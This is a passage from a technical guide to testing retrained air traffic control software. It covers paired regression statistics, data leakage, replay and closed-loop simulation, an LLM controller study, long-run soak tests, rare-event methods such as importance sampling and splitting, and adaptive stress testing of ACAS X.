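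The scoring rules can also hide a fault. In the FAA method, a warning counts only if it comes a minimum time before the loss of separation, between one and five minutes depending on the tool. The exception is a pop-up, a conflict that begins within that minimum time after a clearance. Since no tool can foresee a controller's instruction, any warning before the loss of separation counts for a pop-up. With a five-minute minimum, the Type T event is a pop-up, because the aircraft lose separation three and a half minutes after the clearance. The tool's warning with 90 seconds left would count as a success, and a centre that scored its regression set this way would miss the fault in Type T descents. A stricter rule for pop-ups would require a warning within, say, 20 seconds after the clearance.

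### The paired comparison

Suppose the regression set contains 10,000 recorded encounters that all need a warning. The old version misses 40 and the new one misses 30. If these results came from two separate sets of traffic, they would be weak evidence of an improvement, with a p-value of about 0.23. But both versions ran on the same encounters, so engineers can compare the results one by one.

| | New version warns | New version misses |
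| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version warns | 9,952 | 8 |
| Old version misses | 18 | 22 |

The 9,974 encounters on which the versions agree don't help to decide which is better. The evidence is in the other 26, of which the new version fixes 18 and breaks 8. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 26 would be a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be

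$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{8}\binom{26}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{26} \approx 0.08.$$

Two equally good versions would produce such a result about one time in 13. The new version is probably better, but it could still break slightly more than it fixes, because the 95% confidence interval for the share of changes that are breakages is 14% to 52%.

Paglione and colleagues use a chi-squared approximation for the same comparison. It divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum. Here that gives 100/26, or 3.85, and a p-value just under 0.05. A team with a threshold of 0.05 would accept the new version using the approximation but reject it using the exact test. The exact test is the right one here because so few encounters changed.

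Their own example shows how a non-significant result can be misread. They ran a prototype tool on two hours of Indianapolis traffic with 211 conflicts, then again with a 60-knot error added to the wind forecast. With the bad forecast, the tool missed 12 conflicts it had caught before and caught 6 it had missed. The approximation gives a p-value of 0.16 (the exact test gives 0.24), and they concluded that the forecast had no significant effect on missed conflicts. They also read the 0.16 as a 16% chance that the two runs were equivalent. This is a common mistake, because the p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven *if* the runs were equivalent. A 60-knot wind error very likely does harm a conflict tool, and false warnings rose clearly, from 449 to 522, but eighteen changed encounters were too few to show the effect on misses. A safety case that includes the claim "no significant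 increase in missed conflicts" should also give the size of increase the test could have detected.

Simulating more traffic would show whether the total number of misses had changed. If the same proportions held over 20,000 encounters, with 36 fixed and 16 broken, the p-value would be below 0.01, but there would also be 16 new misses to explain instead of 8.

Each of the eight encounters that the old version handled and the new version missed needs its own explanation, whatever the total number of misses. A new miss is more dangerous than an old one because controllers already check the old version's weak spots but won't be looking for failures where it worked.

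The engineers can start by sorting the eight misses by how badly the new version failed. If the old version warned 2 minutes and 2 seconds ahead and the new one 1 minute and 58 seconds, the difference is a single radar update and the miss is close to harmless. If the new version never warned, the engineers can rerun the encounter with the true descent rate in place of the transmitted one to see whether the new input variable caused the failure. They can also retrain the model from a different random starting point. If a miss disappears and others appear elsewhere, it came from chance in the training, and the next retraining will produce a different handful of misses. In that case, repairing the eight one at a time is pointless, and the tool needs more margin.

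### What a good total can hide

Suppose that 300 of the 10,000 encounters involve a Type T. The same totals could then break down like this:

| Encounters | Old version misses | Fixed | Broken | New version misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type T | 20 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| All other types | 20 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| Total | 40 | 18 | 8 | 30 |

The fix cuts Type T misses from 20 to 5, but the new version does worse with other aircraft. Whether it is better overall depends on how common the Type T is. If the engineers deliberately collected Type T encounters, making them ten times as frequent in the test set as in the sector, the old version's 20 misses should count as 2 and the new version's 5 as 0.5. The weighted total for all aircraft then rises from 22 to 25.5, so the change has made the airspace less safe.

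Splitting the results by aircraft type, airline, sector and wind will reveal some problems of this kind, but it will also produce false alarms. With 40 aircraft types and a significance threshold of 0.05, about two types will look worse by chance alone. A bad result for a subgroup is a reason to look at its individual encounters, and a rare type may have too few encounters for any statistical test.

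Leakage, in which information from the test reaches the model during training, is harder to notice because it makes the results look good. It happens easily with time-shifted traffic. If one copy of a flight, moved by 5 minutes, is in the training data and another, moved by 12, is in the test set, the model has already been trained on that descent. Information about the future can leak too. A program that smooths a radar track usually averages positions before and after each moment, so the descent rate it calculates at the start of a descent is partly based on later positions. Relabelled clearances have the same problem because engineers work out how long a crew waited from what the aircraft did next. A tool tested on such data reacts sooner than it can in service. The remedy is to run the raw messages, in the order they arrived, through the same software that will process them live, and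 to check that the results don't change.

When engineers choose a version by its score on a test set, that score is too good, even without data leakage. Suppose they train 20 versions of equal quality. Each misses the same 22 hard encounters, plus about 18 others that depend on chance in the training. The second number will vary by about 4 from one version to the next, and the luckiest of the 20 will have around 10. Its total of 32 misses looks like a one-fifth improvement on the average of 40, but the difference is due to chance. A regression set that the engineers run every week is still useful for finding breakages, but the final figure has to come from the held-back encounters.

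### What replay cannot judge

Replay works for testing the tool's first output. Engineers run both versions on the same recorded traffic to see whether each one warns. Replay stops working once someone would have acted on that output.

Suppose aircraft A and B are on crossing paths, and a tool that proposes solutions to conflicts advises turning A to the left. In the recording, the controller told B to descend instead. The replay therefore shows B descending and A flying straight on, the conflict disappears, and the tool's advice looks unnecessary. The replay doesn't show whether the left turn would have worked or would have put A in the path of a third aircraft. A tool that only warns has a weaker form of the same problem, because an earlier warning leads to an earlier instruction and so to different traffic ten minutes later.

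A closed-loop run can count those later conflicts, but its result depends on the simulated controller and aircraft as well as on the tool. Self-driving car researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is worthwhile. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its model among simulated vehicles that react to it but tests it among replayed ones, because with reactive vehicles the test result would also depend on the accuracy of the simulation. *DriveE2E* (2025) uses a similar hybrid and lists as a limitation that the other vehicles don't react to the car under test.

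The hybrid suits air traffic somewhat better than road traffic, because an airliner in cruise normally keeps to its clearance until a controller changes it, while a driver brakes when another car cuts in. A replay of the surrounding aircraft therefore mostly leaves out the controller's reaction, and a simulation of one sector needs only one or two controllers.

Closed-loop runs also make the paired comparison harder. Once the two versions lead to different instructions, the traffic diverges, and an encounter in one run may have no counterpart in the other. The engineers can still start both versions from the same traffic, with the same wind and the same random draws for each aircraft, and compare the number of misses in each pair of runs. Each pair then gives one comparison for an hour or a day of simulated traffic, so they need many pairs.

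Tests that need less computation can sometimes replace part of this work. *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023) covers software that manoeuvres an aircraft to keep it clear of others. The researchers ran 122,416 traffic configurations without feedback and found that measures from those runs were a good proxy for the inefficiency of the full closed-loop flights. These runs can help in choosing which cases to simulate fully, but the result doesn't show that they predict losses of separation.

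### A language-model test with a fixed pilot

In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) measured directly how much a tool's own earlier errors can affect its later output. They transcribed the radio exchanges of a light aircraft touring San Francisco Bay, which gave 36 pilot transmissions, each paired with a controller's reply. Nine language models then generated the controller's side of the conversation. Each received the pilot's real transmissions one at a time, with one of five sets of instructions that ranged from a few lines to a detailed script. Half of the runs also included the transcript of a different flight as an example.

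The important difference between runs was the conversation history. In half of the runs, it contained the model's own earlier replies. In the other half, the researchers replaced those replies with what the real controller had said, so an early mistake couldn't affect later turns. With three repeats of each combination, they collected 540 conversations and 19,440 replies.

ROUGE-L measured how closely the models' replies matched the real controller's, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards shared words in the same order. With the example flight included, the shortest instructions scored 0.244 whether the models saw their own earlier replies or the real ones. The most detailed script scored 0.159 with the models' own replies and 0.224 with the real ones. Under that script, models began to answer just "Roger", and each "Roger" in the history made the next one more likely. A test that reset the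 history at every turn would have missed most of this failure.

To write the detailed instructions, the researchers had a pilot review the models' mistakes, then turned those mistakes into rules. The most scripted version came last even though it included set replies to this flight's pilot transmissions, which gave it part of the test in advance. Some of the rules were wrong. When the pilot reads back "at or below 1400", the scripted reply is "Roger", but the real controller ended radar service at that point and handed the aircraft to Hayward tower. Accumulated error therefore explains only part of the collapse.

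Similarity is a crude measure because several different replies can be correct. The team also had another language model, GPT-5.5, rate 4,500 replies from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. The models scored about 4.1 for handling call signs and for conciseness, and 2.1 for operational correctness. The average reply was probably worse, since GPT-5.5 rated only the 25 replies in each configuration that were most similar to the real controller's. However, the models had no radar picture, and no controller could work well from the radio alone.

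To check the judge, one human expert rated 180 of the same replies. The team deliberately included many that the judge had scored badly. The rank correlation between the two sets of overall ratings was 0.67, and the weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.60. The expert's ratings were 0.79 points higher on average, and 1.44 points higher on the replies that the judge had rated 1 or 2. Ghazanfari and colleagues consider a harsh judge safer for screening, which is reasonable. But the expert could see the judge's scores while rating, which probably brought their ratings closer together, and a single expert's ratings can't show how closely two humans would have agreed. A safety case would also need the rate at which the judge passes replies that experts, working blind, call unsafe, which a correlation doesn't measure.

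A tool that warns of conflicts avoids most of this difficulty, because the simulator can calculate whether a warning was due. Tools that propose instructions are harder to assess, because an instruction can keep aircraft apart and still be one that no competent controller would give.

### What a longer test adds

Running one summer week a thousand times produces 19 years of simulated traffic. If no failures occur, the upper bound on the failure rate falls, but only for that week's weather, runway directions and military activity, and usually for a single edition of the airspace data, which changes every 28 days.

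Testing other conditions requires other days, and some conditions occur less than once a year. Before Hong Kong fully switched to its new system, an air show in nearby Zhuhai led staff to enter a flight plan outside the region's airspace, which they generally don't handle. Protective measures then activated on a small number of workstations, which didn't process the plan, according to a letter in the South China Morning Post. If a condition can't be tested in time, the centre can avoid exposing the new system to it for a while. PortCalls reports that NATS, as a consultant, advised Hong Kong to introduce the system partially, one reason being to avoid running full services on it during the typhoon season.

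Engineers running replay tests don't have to wait for the seasons to change, because they can choose days from an archive. An archive like London's, which goes back to 2016, lets them pick 100 days that differ as much as possible: storms, strong winds, each runway direction, the first day of a new airspace edition, a strike in neighbouring airspace. These days cover a far wider range of conditions than 100 consecutive days would, for the same computing time. Older days have older sector layouts and fewer of the newest aircraft, so the sample must also include recent days.

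Testing for faults that grow with time requires one continuous run rather than a restart for each simulated day. Suppose the software fails to release 50 kilobytes of memory for each finished flight. At 6,000 flights a day, it loses 300 megabytes a day, and a machine with 8 gigabytes of spare memory fails after about 27 days. Restarting the program for each of 100 selected days would hide the fault. A continuous run of one week would also end before the failure, but a graph of memory use would show a steady rise.

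Counter faults give no such sign before they occur. A counter that records milliseconds in 32 bits returns to zero after 49.7 days, so a month-long test ends too early to show the fault. Engineers can instead start the counter close to its limit, so that it rolls over within minutes. Running the simulation faster than real time makes the memory fault appear sooner, because that fault depends on the number of flights, but it does not speed up a counter that reads the computer's own clock. Engineers can also test how the tool handles stale data by cutting off the wind forecast or holding back a new airspace edition, then checking how soon the tool reports that its data are out of date.

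Almost all published test durations are for entirely new control systems, and no comparable figure for a retrained model appears to be public. Hong Kong Free Press (2015) reported that Hong Kong's new system had to run for 31 days in a row on actual data, and that it failed once to execute an order in July 2015. ICAO sets no fixed length for stability testing, only an agreed period that includes normal operations and the expected load. It suggests one or two weeks of shadow running, or longer for complex changes, and at least a month of observation once the system is live. In the Philippines, staff had run a new system alongside the old one since the previous year, and BusinessMirror heard that such checks take months and perhaps years. Australian Aviation reports that Australia installed its new civil and military system at two centres and began intensive testing before its expected introduction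 in 2027.

Even 31 days is too short to reveal some faults, and the restart schedule matters as much as the length of the run. The South China Morning Post's *Glitch-prone Hong Kong air traffic control system needs regular reboots* reported that, once the system was in service, 53 of its 70 workstations needed a reboot every two weeks to keep them from slowing down. A centre that plans fortnightly restarts should run its test for well over two weeks without one, to find out what happens if a restart is missed.

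For the Type T fix, a five-week continuous run would include at least one change of airspace data and two and a half restart intervals. The 100 selected days can run on other machines at the same time.

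## Searching for rare failures

A hundred well-chosen days and a five-week run cover a wide range of conditions, but a failure that needs several unlikely things at once may never occur in them. The obvious remedy is to simulate random traffic until it does. If a failure has probability $p$ per run, $n$ independent runs produce about $np$ failures, and that count typically varies by $\sqrt{np}$ from one test to the next. The relative error of the estimate is therefore

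$$\frac{\sqrt{np}}{np} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}},$$

and getting it down to 10% takes $n = 100/p$ runs. That is one standard error. To be within 10% with 95% confidence, engineers need nearly four times as many.

This is practical for the conflict tool alone. Its target allows one missed warning in about 3,200 conflicts, so the test needs 320,000 simulated conflicts. At 12 seconds of computing for each ten-minute conflict, 1,000 machines finish in about an hour. The centre may also want to know how often the tool and the controller both miss a conflict and the short-term alert also fails. With the earlier figures of 1 in 100 for the controller and 1 in 10 for the alert, $p$ is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per conflict and the test takes six weeks on the same machines. At $p = 10^{-8}$ it takes 10¹⁰ runs and almost four years, and only about 100 of those runs end in a failure.

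### Encounter models

Estimating a failure rate requires a program that generates situations about as often as they occur in real traffic. For collision avoidance, engineers use encounter models like those in the TCAS studies. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) explains how to build one. Analysts find encounters in radar recordings, extract quantities such as speed, altitude and turn rate, and fit a joint distribution to them. The distribution has to be joint because the quantities depend on one another. For example, aircraft tend to fly faster at high altitude, so a model that drew speed and altitude independently would produce some airliners flying too slowly to stay airborne.

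An encounter model usually consists of two Bayesian networks, in which the probability of each quantity depends on a few others. One network is used to draw the starting state of both aircraft. The other gives the probability of each change from one time step to the next, and the simulator applies it repeatedly to produce the two flight paths. The American models that preceded ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, were built from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States.

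An encounter model leaves out the flight hours when no aircraft are close to each other, which saves a great deal of computing even without a more advanced method. In one set of 75 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was about 4 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, which is high enough to measure easily with plain random simulation.

The invented centre can't use one of these models unchanged, because collision avoidance is most active in the last minute, while the conflict tool has to warn at least two minutes before separation is lost. The centre needs a model of encounters lasting five minutes or more, fitted to its own recordings up to the point where a controller intervened.

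### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means drawing dangerous conditions more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. Let $x$ stand for everything random in a run, $f(x)$ for its probability density in real traffic and $g(x)$ for the density that the engineers use instead. They count each failure with the weight $f(x)/g(x)$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}.$$

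If $g$ makes a condition 500 times as common as it really is, each failure under that condition counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is correct on average, provided that $g$ can produce every failure that $f$ can.

Take the new version of the conflict tool, which reads the descent rate that the aircraft transmits. Suppose this value is missing for the first 90 seconds in 1 Type T descent in 1,000, and the tool then often warns too late. The engineers run 1,000 conflicts and leave the value out of half of them, so each failure without it has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If the tool warns late in 300 of those 500 runs and in none of the others, the estimate is

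$$\frac{300 \times 0.002}{1000} = 6 \times 10^{-4},$$

with a standard error of about 5%. Plain random simulation would need roughly 700,000 runs for the same precision.

Suppose the tool has another weakness that nobody knows about. It misses aircraft that start down slowly and steepen later, which makes it miss another 1 in 1,000 Type T conflicts in real traffic and raises the true miss rate to 1.6 × 10⁻³. The engineers, thinking of the original incident, have drawn mostly steady, fast descents, and under their $g$ the slow starters are 1,000 times rarer than in reality. A test of 1,000 runs has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including one of these misses. About 999 in 1,000 such tests therefore give an estimate near 6 × 10⁻⁴, less than half the true rate, with a small standard error. In the remaining test, the single slow starter has a weight of 1,000 and pushes the estimated probability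 above 1. The average over all the tests is correct, but engineers who run only one will almost certainly get the low estimate.

The usual check is that the weights of all the runs average 1. Here they would average about 0.999, which is too close to 1 to raise suspicion. A better precaution is to draw a tenth of the runs from the real distribution $f$, which keeps every weight at or below 10 and prevents the absurd estimates. The engineers would still need about 100,000 runs to see ten of the unknown misses.

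The ideal $g$ would produce only failures, each in proportion to its real frequency, but writing it down requires already knowing $p$. The cross-entropy method approaches it by drawing runs from the current $g$, selecting those that failed or came closest to failing, refitting $g$ to them, and repeating the process. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), each refit minimises a measure of the distance between $g$ and the ideal distribution, and for common families such as the normal it amounts to an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit. Analysts have used the method on aircraft collision avoidance systems.

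But automatic tuning can cause the slow-starter problem by itself. *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents* (Romani de Oliveira and Musiak, 2018), written at Boeing, points out that the optimisers used for tuning tend to settle on a small region of the possible conditions and neglect others that matter. The resulting estimate can be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

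### Splitting

Splitting leaves the random draws alone and works on the runs that are already going badly. The engineers define stages of increasing closeness to the failure. They start $N$ runs, save the state of each one that reaches the first stage, and discard the rest. They then restart $N$ new runs from the saved states, with fresh random draws, and see which of these reach the next stage. If $\gamma_k$ is the share that gets from stage $k-1$ to stage $k$, the probability of the failure is the product

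$$p = \gamma_1 \gamma_2 \cdots \gamma_m.$$

For $p = 10^{-8}$ in four stages of 10⁻² each, the squared relative error is about

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} \frac{1-\gamma_k}{\gamma_k N} \approx \frac{400}{N}.$$

For an error of 10%, $400/N$ must equal 0.01, so $N$ is 40,000 and the whole test takes 160,000 stage runs instead of 10¹⁰. The 1,000 machines would finish in about half an hour instead of almost four years.

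This calculation is idealised because it treats the restarted runs as independent, although many share an ancestor. If all 40,000 runs in the last stage descend from three runs in the first, the estimate depends on what happened by chance in those three. Romani de Oliveira and Musiak describe this loss of diversity as a common reason why estimates vary widely or the search finds no failures at all.

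One variant of splitting makes a fixed number of copies of every run that reaches a stage. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) explains that too few copies increase the variance and too many make the computing effort grow exponentially. If a run reaches the next stage with probability $\gamma = 0.01$, making 100 copies keeps the number of runs steady on average, while making 200 doubles it at every stage.

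The measure of closeness is harder to choose. Dean and Dupuis (2007), in *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation*, proved that the number of runs stays manageable only if this measure satisfies a mathematical condition. Distance between the aircraft is a natural choice for collisions but a poor one for late warnings. A Type T whose transmitted rate is missing is already at risk of a late warning when it is 30 miles from the crossing traffic, while two aircraft six miles apart on parallel tracks are not.

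*On Computer-Intensive Simulation and Estimation Methods for Rare Event Analysis* (2013), a paper on epidemics, emphasises the practical advantage that splitting works without changes to the code that simulates the paths, whereas importance sampling changes how that code makes its random draws. Engineers using splitting do have to save and restore the complete state of a run, including whatever the tool under test keeps in memory. If the tool's supplier doesn't allow that, they can rerun the simulation from the start with the same random numbers up to the point they would have restored, but this takes longer.

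### A collision risk estimate from NLR

Blom, Bakker and Krystul (2007) applied splitting to a free-flight concept, in which crews use airborne equipment to keep their own aircraft apart from others. Two aircraft start at the same level about 250 kilometres apart and fly towards each other, each at 240 metres a second, so they would meet after a little under nine minutes. The study defined eight stages, and a pair reaches each one when the aircraft come within a cylinder of the size set for that stage. For the first three stages, a prediction that they will do so some minutes ahead also counts.

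| Stage | Cylinder diameter (nautical miles) | Cylinder height (feet) | Prediction (minutes ahead) | Share reaching it, first test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 1,000 | 8 | 0.993 |
| 2 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.295 |
| 3 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 5 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.000271 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.206 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 500 | 0 | 0.427 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 250 | 0 | 0.855 |
| 8 (collision) | 0.054 | 131 | 0 | 0.810 |

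Ordinary splitting failed here because it typically gave zero from stage 4 onwards, and so a misleading collision risk of zero. Nearly all the aircraft pairs that reach that stage have a rare equipment failure, which none of the simulated runs happened to include.

The researchers therefore divided the runs into four groups, according to whether global communication support and the first aircraft's decision-making loop were each working. They kept 5,000 runs in each group at every stage, made switches between groups more frequent than in reality, and used weights to correct for this. In effect, they used importance sampling within splitting. Ten tests of 20,000 runs each gave a mean collision probability of 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ with a standard deviation of 0.8 × 10⁻⁸, or about 4% of the mean. Plain simulation would need about three billion runs to be that precise.

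Runs with communication down and the first aircraft's decision loop working accounted for 98.4% of the risk. When Blom and colleagues made the airborne separation systems 100 times more reliable and repeated the tests, the collision probability fell 100-fold. A designer can use this result to decide which part to improve. It also means that the risk estimate is only as accurate as the reliability figures used. If communication fails ten times as often as they assumed, the collision risk is about ten times as high, and the 4% doesn't include this uncertainty.

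In later work from the laboratory, Stroeve, Bakker and colleagues (2021) applied the approach to drones and urban air taxis and broke down the risk by global failure condition. A centre can do the same for a conflict tool by estimating the risk separately with the radar feed working and with it degraded, and weighting each result by how often that condition occurs.

### Adaptive stress testing of ACAS X

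Importance sampling works best when engineers already know which conditions are dangerous, whereas adaptive stress testing searches for those conditions. A learning algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation and tries to find the most likely sequence that ends in a failure. Likelihood matters because almost any system fails under extreme enough disturbances, and a list of implausible accidents would not help a designer.

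*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes using the method on prototypes of ACAS X for the FAA. ACAS X chooses its instructions using a large table of penalties, whereas TCAS follows hand-written rules. The table gives the expected penalty of each possible instruction for every combination of relative altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous instruction and the time until the aircraft meet horizontally. Designers assign a large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to issuing an alert and to strengthening or reversing an instruction, and a program fills in the table by working backwards from the moment of closest approach. In flight, the system weights the penalties by the probability of each state the aircraft might be in and picks the instruction with the lowest total.

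As with a learned model, nobody can find the table's errors by reading through it. According to Katz and colleagues, tuning the table took 15 months of alternating between simulation and adjustment.

In the stress test, the simulation advances one second at a time. The algorithm picks a seed, a number that fixes the simulator's next random draw, and the simulator returns the likelihood of the resulting disturbance $x_t$ given the current state $s_t$. The score of a complete run is

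$$\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) + \begin{cases} R & \text{if it ends in a near mid-air collision} \\ -d & \text{if not,} \end{cases}$$

where $R$ is a fixed reward and $d$ the distance by which the aircraft missed each other. The miss distance draws the search towards close encounters. Once it has found a collision, only the logarithms are left to improve, and maximising their sum is the same as maximising the probability density of the whole path.

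The search builds a tree of seeds. At each branch, it usually follows the seed whose average score so far, plus a bonus for rarely tried seeds, is highest. Once it leaves the known part of the tree, it picks seeds at random until the simulation ends, then updates the averages along its path. Because the algorithm handles only seeds, it needs no access to the system's internal state. The FAA had supplied ACAS X as a compiled program, so nobody outside could read that state.

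Each of 100 searches started from a two-aircraft encounter drawn from a Lincoln Laboratory encounter model and ran 2,000 simulations of up to 50 seconds each. The search algorithm could control the pilots' own manoeuvres. The sensors had no noise, and the pilots always followed instructions, responding five seconds after the first and three seconds after each later one.

Eighteen of the 100 searches ended in a near mid-air collision. Often the two aircraft crossed in altitude during a pilot's five-second delay. An instruction to climb that was sensible when ACAS X issued it then made the aircraft that was now lower climb towards the other. Other failures involved tight turns, sudden vertical manoeuvres, or a pilot who moved the wrong way before complying. Most failures had several causes. Random simulation found no near mid-air collisions in the same computing time on the same laptop.

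With three aircraft converging on one point, 25 of 100 searches found a collision. In some of these collisions, all three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and normally one aircraft receives conflicting messages and stays level while the others go around it. The development team already knew of the problem, which also affected TCAS, and was working on it.

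These results do not give a failure rate. The 18% comes from encounters that the researchers chose because they were likely to go wrong, and the search made 2,000 attempts to cause a collision in each one. The likelihoods cannot be compared with a target of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ accidents per flight hour either. One collision has a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, but that number would change if the manoeuvres were measured in metres instead of feet. The 82 searches that found no collision are also hard to interpret, because the researchers could not tell whether no collision was possible or the search had missed it.

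Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and the other with TCAS II version 7.1, and rewarded the algorithm when only one of the two systems failed. They kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting encounters. They found 28 paths on which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, and 39 on which TCAS failed and ACAS X did not.

| | Failing paths | Starting encounters they came from |
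| --- | --- | --- |
| Only ACAS X fails | 28 | 10 |
| Only TCAS fails | 39 | 22 |

The right-hand column is the better comparison, since ten paths from one starting point are not ten independent results. If the two systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur about one time in 20. This is modest evidence that ACAS X is harder for a search to break. For failure rates, Lee and colleagues cite the large random simulations. In these, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters, and halved the number of alerts in another set.

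The individual paths are more informative than the totals, which would not have shown a designer that ACAS X's main advantage was also the source of its failures. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS. This is partly how it avoids unnecessary alerts, but it sometimes hurts performance when an aircraft climbs or descends very fast. In one example, an aircraft turned while climbing at more than 4,800 feet a minute, and TCAS resolved the conflict by alerting earlier. TCAS sometimes reversed its instructions just as the aircraft crossed, and the pilots' delay then made the aircraft cross again.

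### A list of failures or a rate

| Method | Failures found | Failure rate | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain random simulation | Few, in true proportion | Yes | Too few runs to see any |
| Importance sampling | Many, with weights | Yes | The sampling leaves out one kind of failure |
| Splitting | Many, with the path to each | Yes | The late stages descend from a few early runs |
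| Adaptive stress testing | The most likely ones | No | The search misses a failure, or ranks it too low |

A safety case needs both the failure rate, which shows whether the new version meets its target, and the list of failures, which shows what to repair. Running the stress test first makes sense because engineers can use the failures it finds to decide which conditions $g$ has to cover. If the search had found a slow starter, the engineers would have known to make $g$ cover slow starters.

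Formal verification proves mathematically that a certain kind of failure can't happen. Some of the first neural networks it was applied to were compressed versions of the ACAS X table. Katz and colleagues give the example of proving that a network always chooses an upward instruction when both aircraft are flying level and the other one is below. The proof covers every state within its assumptions, including those no simulation would reach. But proofs scale badly, as Lee and colleagues note, so they often cover a simplified model or only part of the system.

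### Attacks on learned agents

Engineers can search for failures in a learned conflict-resolution agent the same way Lee and colleagues did with ACAS X. Some recent work instead uses attacks borrowed from machine-learning security. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) describes drone agents trained to avoid one another with increasing interference in their actions, at four settings from 0.1 to 0.4. With more interference, the agents' scores were lower and varied more across ten repetitions. Robustness training therefore reduced ordinary performance, so a centre that adopts it should also rerun the regression tests.

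The same study attacked its agents with projected gradient descent, which uses a network's gradients to find the input errors that do the most harm. This can show how small an error could make an agent fail, but not how often such an error occurs. The worst error may be one that no radar or transponder ever produces. Adaptive stress testing weighs each disturbance by its likelihood, so the failures it finds are easier to act on.

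An attacker trained by reinforcement learning may also find more failures than a gradient-based one. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) tested agents that manage congestion on a simulated electricity grid. The trained attackers exposed significant weaknesses compared with random or gradient-based disturbances. Air traffic control differs from grid management, but in both, early decisions limit later ones, and an attacker that plans several steps ahead can exploit that. The study does not set a score at which an agent would be safe enough to operate.

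### What no search can find

A search tests only the disturbances its designers include. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, every pilot eventually followed the advisory, so no search could find a failure caused by a crew that kept doing the opposite. That behavior exposed the flaw that TCAS II version 7.1 fixed. The simulated sensors were also noiseless, so no search could find a failure caused by sensor noise.

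Simulation also misses faults in the connections between systems if the simulator passes data straight to the software under test. Flight trials can catch some of what simulation leaves out. The team developing ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, flew 279 scripted encounters, which revealed several performance problems and led to corrections in the simulators. Nine months of airline-style operations across the United States followed. According to Katz and colleagues, these showed that, after years of simulation, the traffic alerts still needed changes and the tracking software needed further adjustment.

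Wrong likelihoods are harder to notice because the search still runs and produces plausible failures. Lee and colleagues judged that sudden aggressive manoeuvres were even rarer than their model implied, since real pilots get a traffic alert first and the simulated ones did not. Overestimating an event's likelihood in this way wastes the designers' time, but the search can miss a failure if the model makes an event seem too rare.

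### Stress testing the Type T fix

The engineers at the invented centre let the search control the Type T's descent rate, when it starts descending, the wind, and whether the transmitted rate arrives at each radar update. They use the number of seconds by which the tool meets its two-minute limit instead of the miss distance, so the search has something to reduce even when the aircraft are far apart.

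Their recordings show that 1% of transmitted values are missing, so they give each update an independent 1% chance of having none. In the original event, the tool has 90 seconds to give its two-minute warning. With an update every four seconds, the value has to be missing 22 times in a row to make the tool late, and the probability of that is

$$0.01^{22} = 10^{-44}.$$

The search will practically never report this failure, because it will rank almost anything else higher, such as an odd gust with a probability of one in a million.

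But missing values come in runs, because a faulty transmitter usually stays faulty for a while. Suppose that after one missing value the next is also missing 90% of the time. The overall share can still be 1%, and the probability becomes

$$0.01 \times 0.9^{21} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-3}.$$

This is now one of the most likely failures, and the search should find it quickly. Both models are consistent with the 1% that the engineers measured. To tell the models apart, the engineers have to measure how long the gaps last, which takes an afternoon with the recordings they already have.

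A search comparing the old and new versions would have missed this case with any model, because the old version also warned late in the original event. Such a search looks for failures the change introduced, so the centre also needs an ordinary search to find failures the change did not fix.

Once the failure is on the list, engineers can use importance sampling to estimate its rate, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁴ per Type T conflict in the earlier example. If Type T descents make up 3% of all conflicts, this adds roughly 2 × 10⁻⁵ to the miss rate, or 6% of the target maximum. If the tool is just as late for every other aircraft type whose value is missing, the rate is twice the target maximum. The engineers could make the tool assume the fastest plausible descent whenever the value is missing, but this would cause more false warnings, and they would have to run the regression set again.

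## Tests with controllers and instructors in the simulator

Running the software alone shows how often the new version warns late. The centre needs real-time simulation with people taking part to learn what a controller does in the seconds that remain, and whether someone who has come to depend on the tool would notice a missing warning.

Experts can watch the software work and grade it as an examiner grades a trainee, which tests the software alone. Controllers can also work with the software while testers observe both, which tests how well they perform together. A tool can pass one test and fail the other. Software that examiners rate highly may still make the controller supervising it less attentive, and software that performs poorly may do no harm because controllers know when to ignore it.

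### An examination for machines

Carvell and colleagues built their examination, Machine Basic Training, from the five-month course that every new NATS trainee takes. Trainees practise in a fictional sector called Medway, then sit examination exercises they haven't seen. Agents do the same in the digital twin. Their developers can run the practice exercises as often as they like but can't see the examination exercises.

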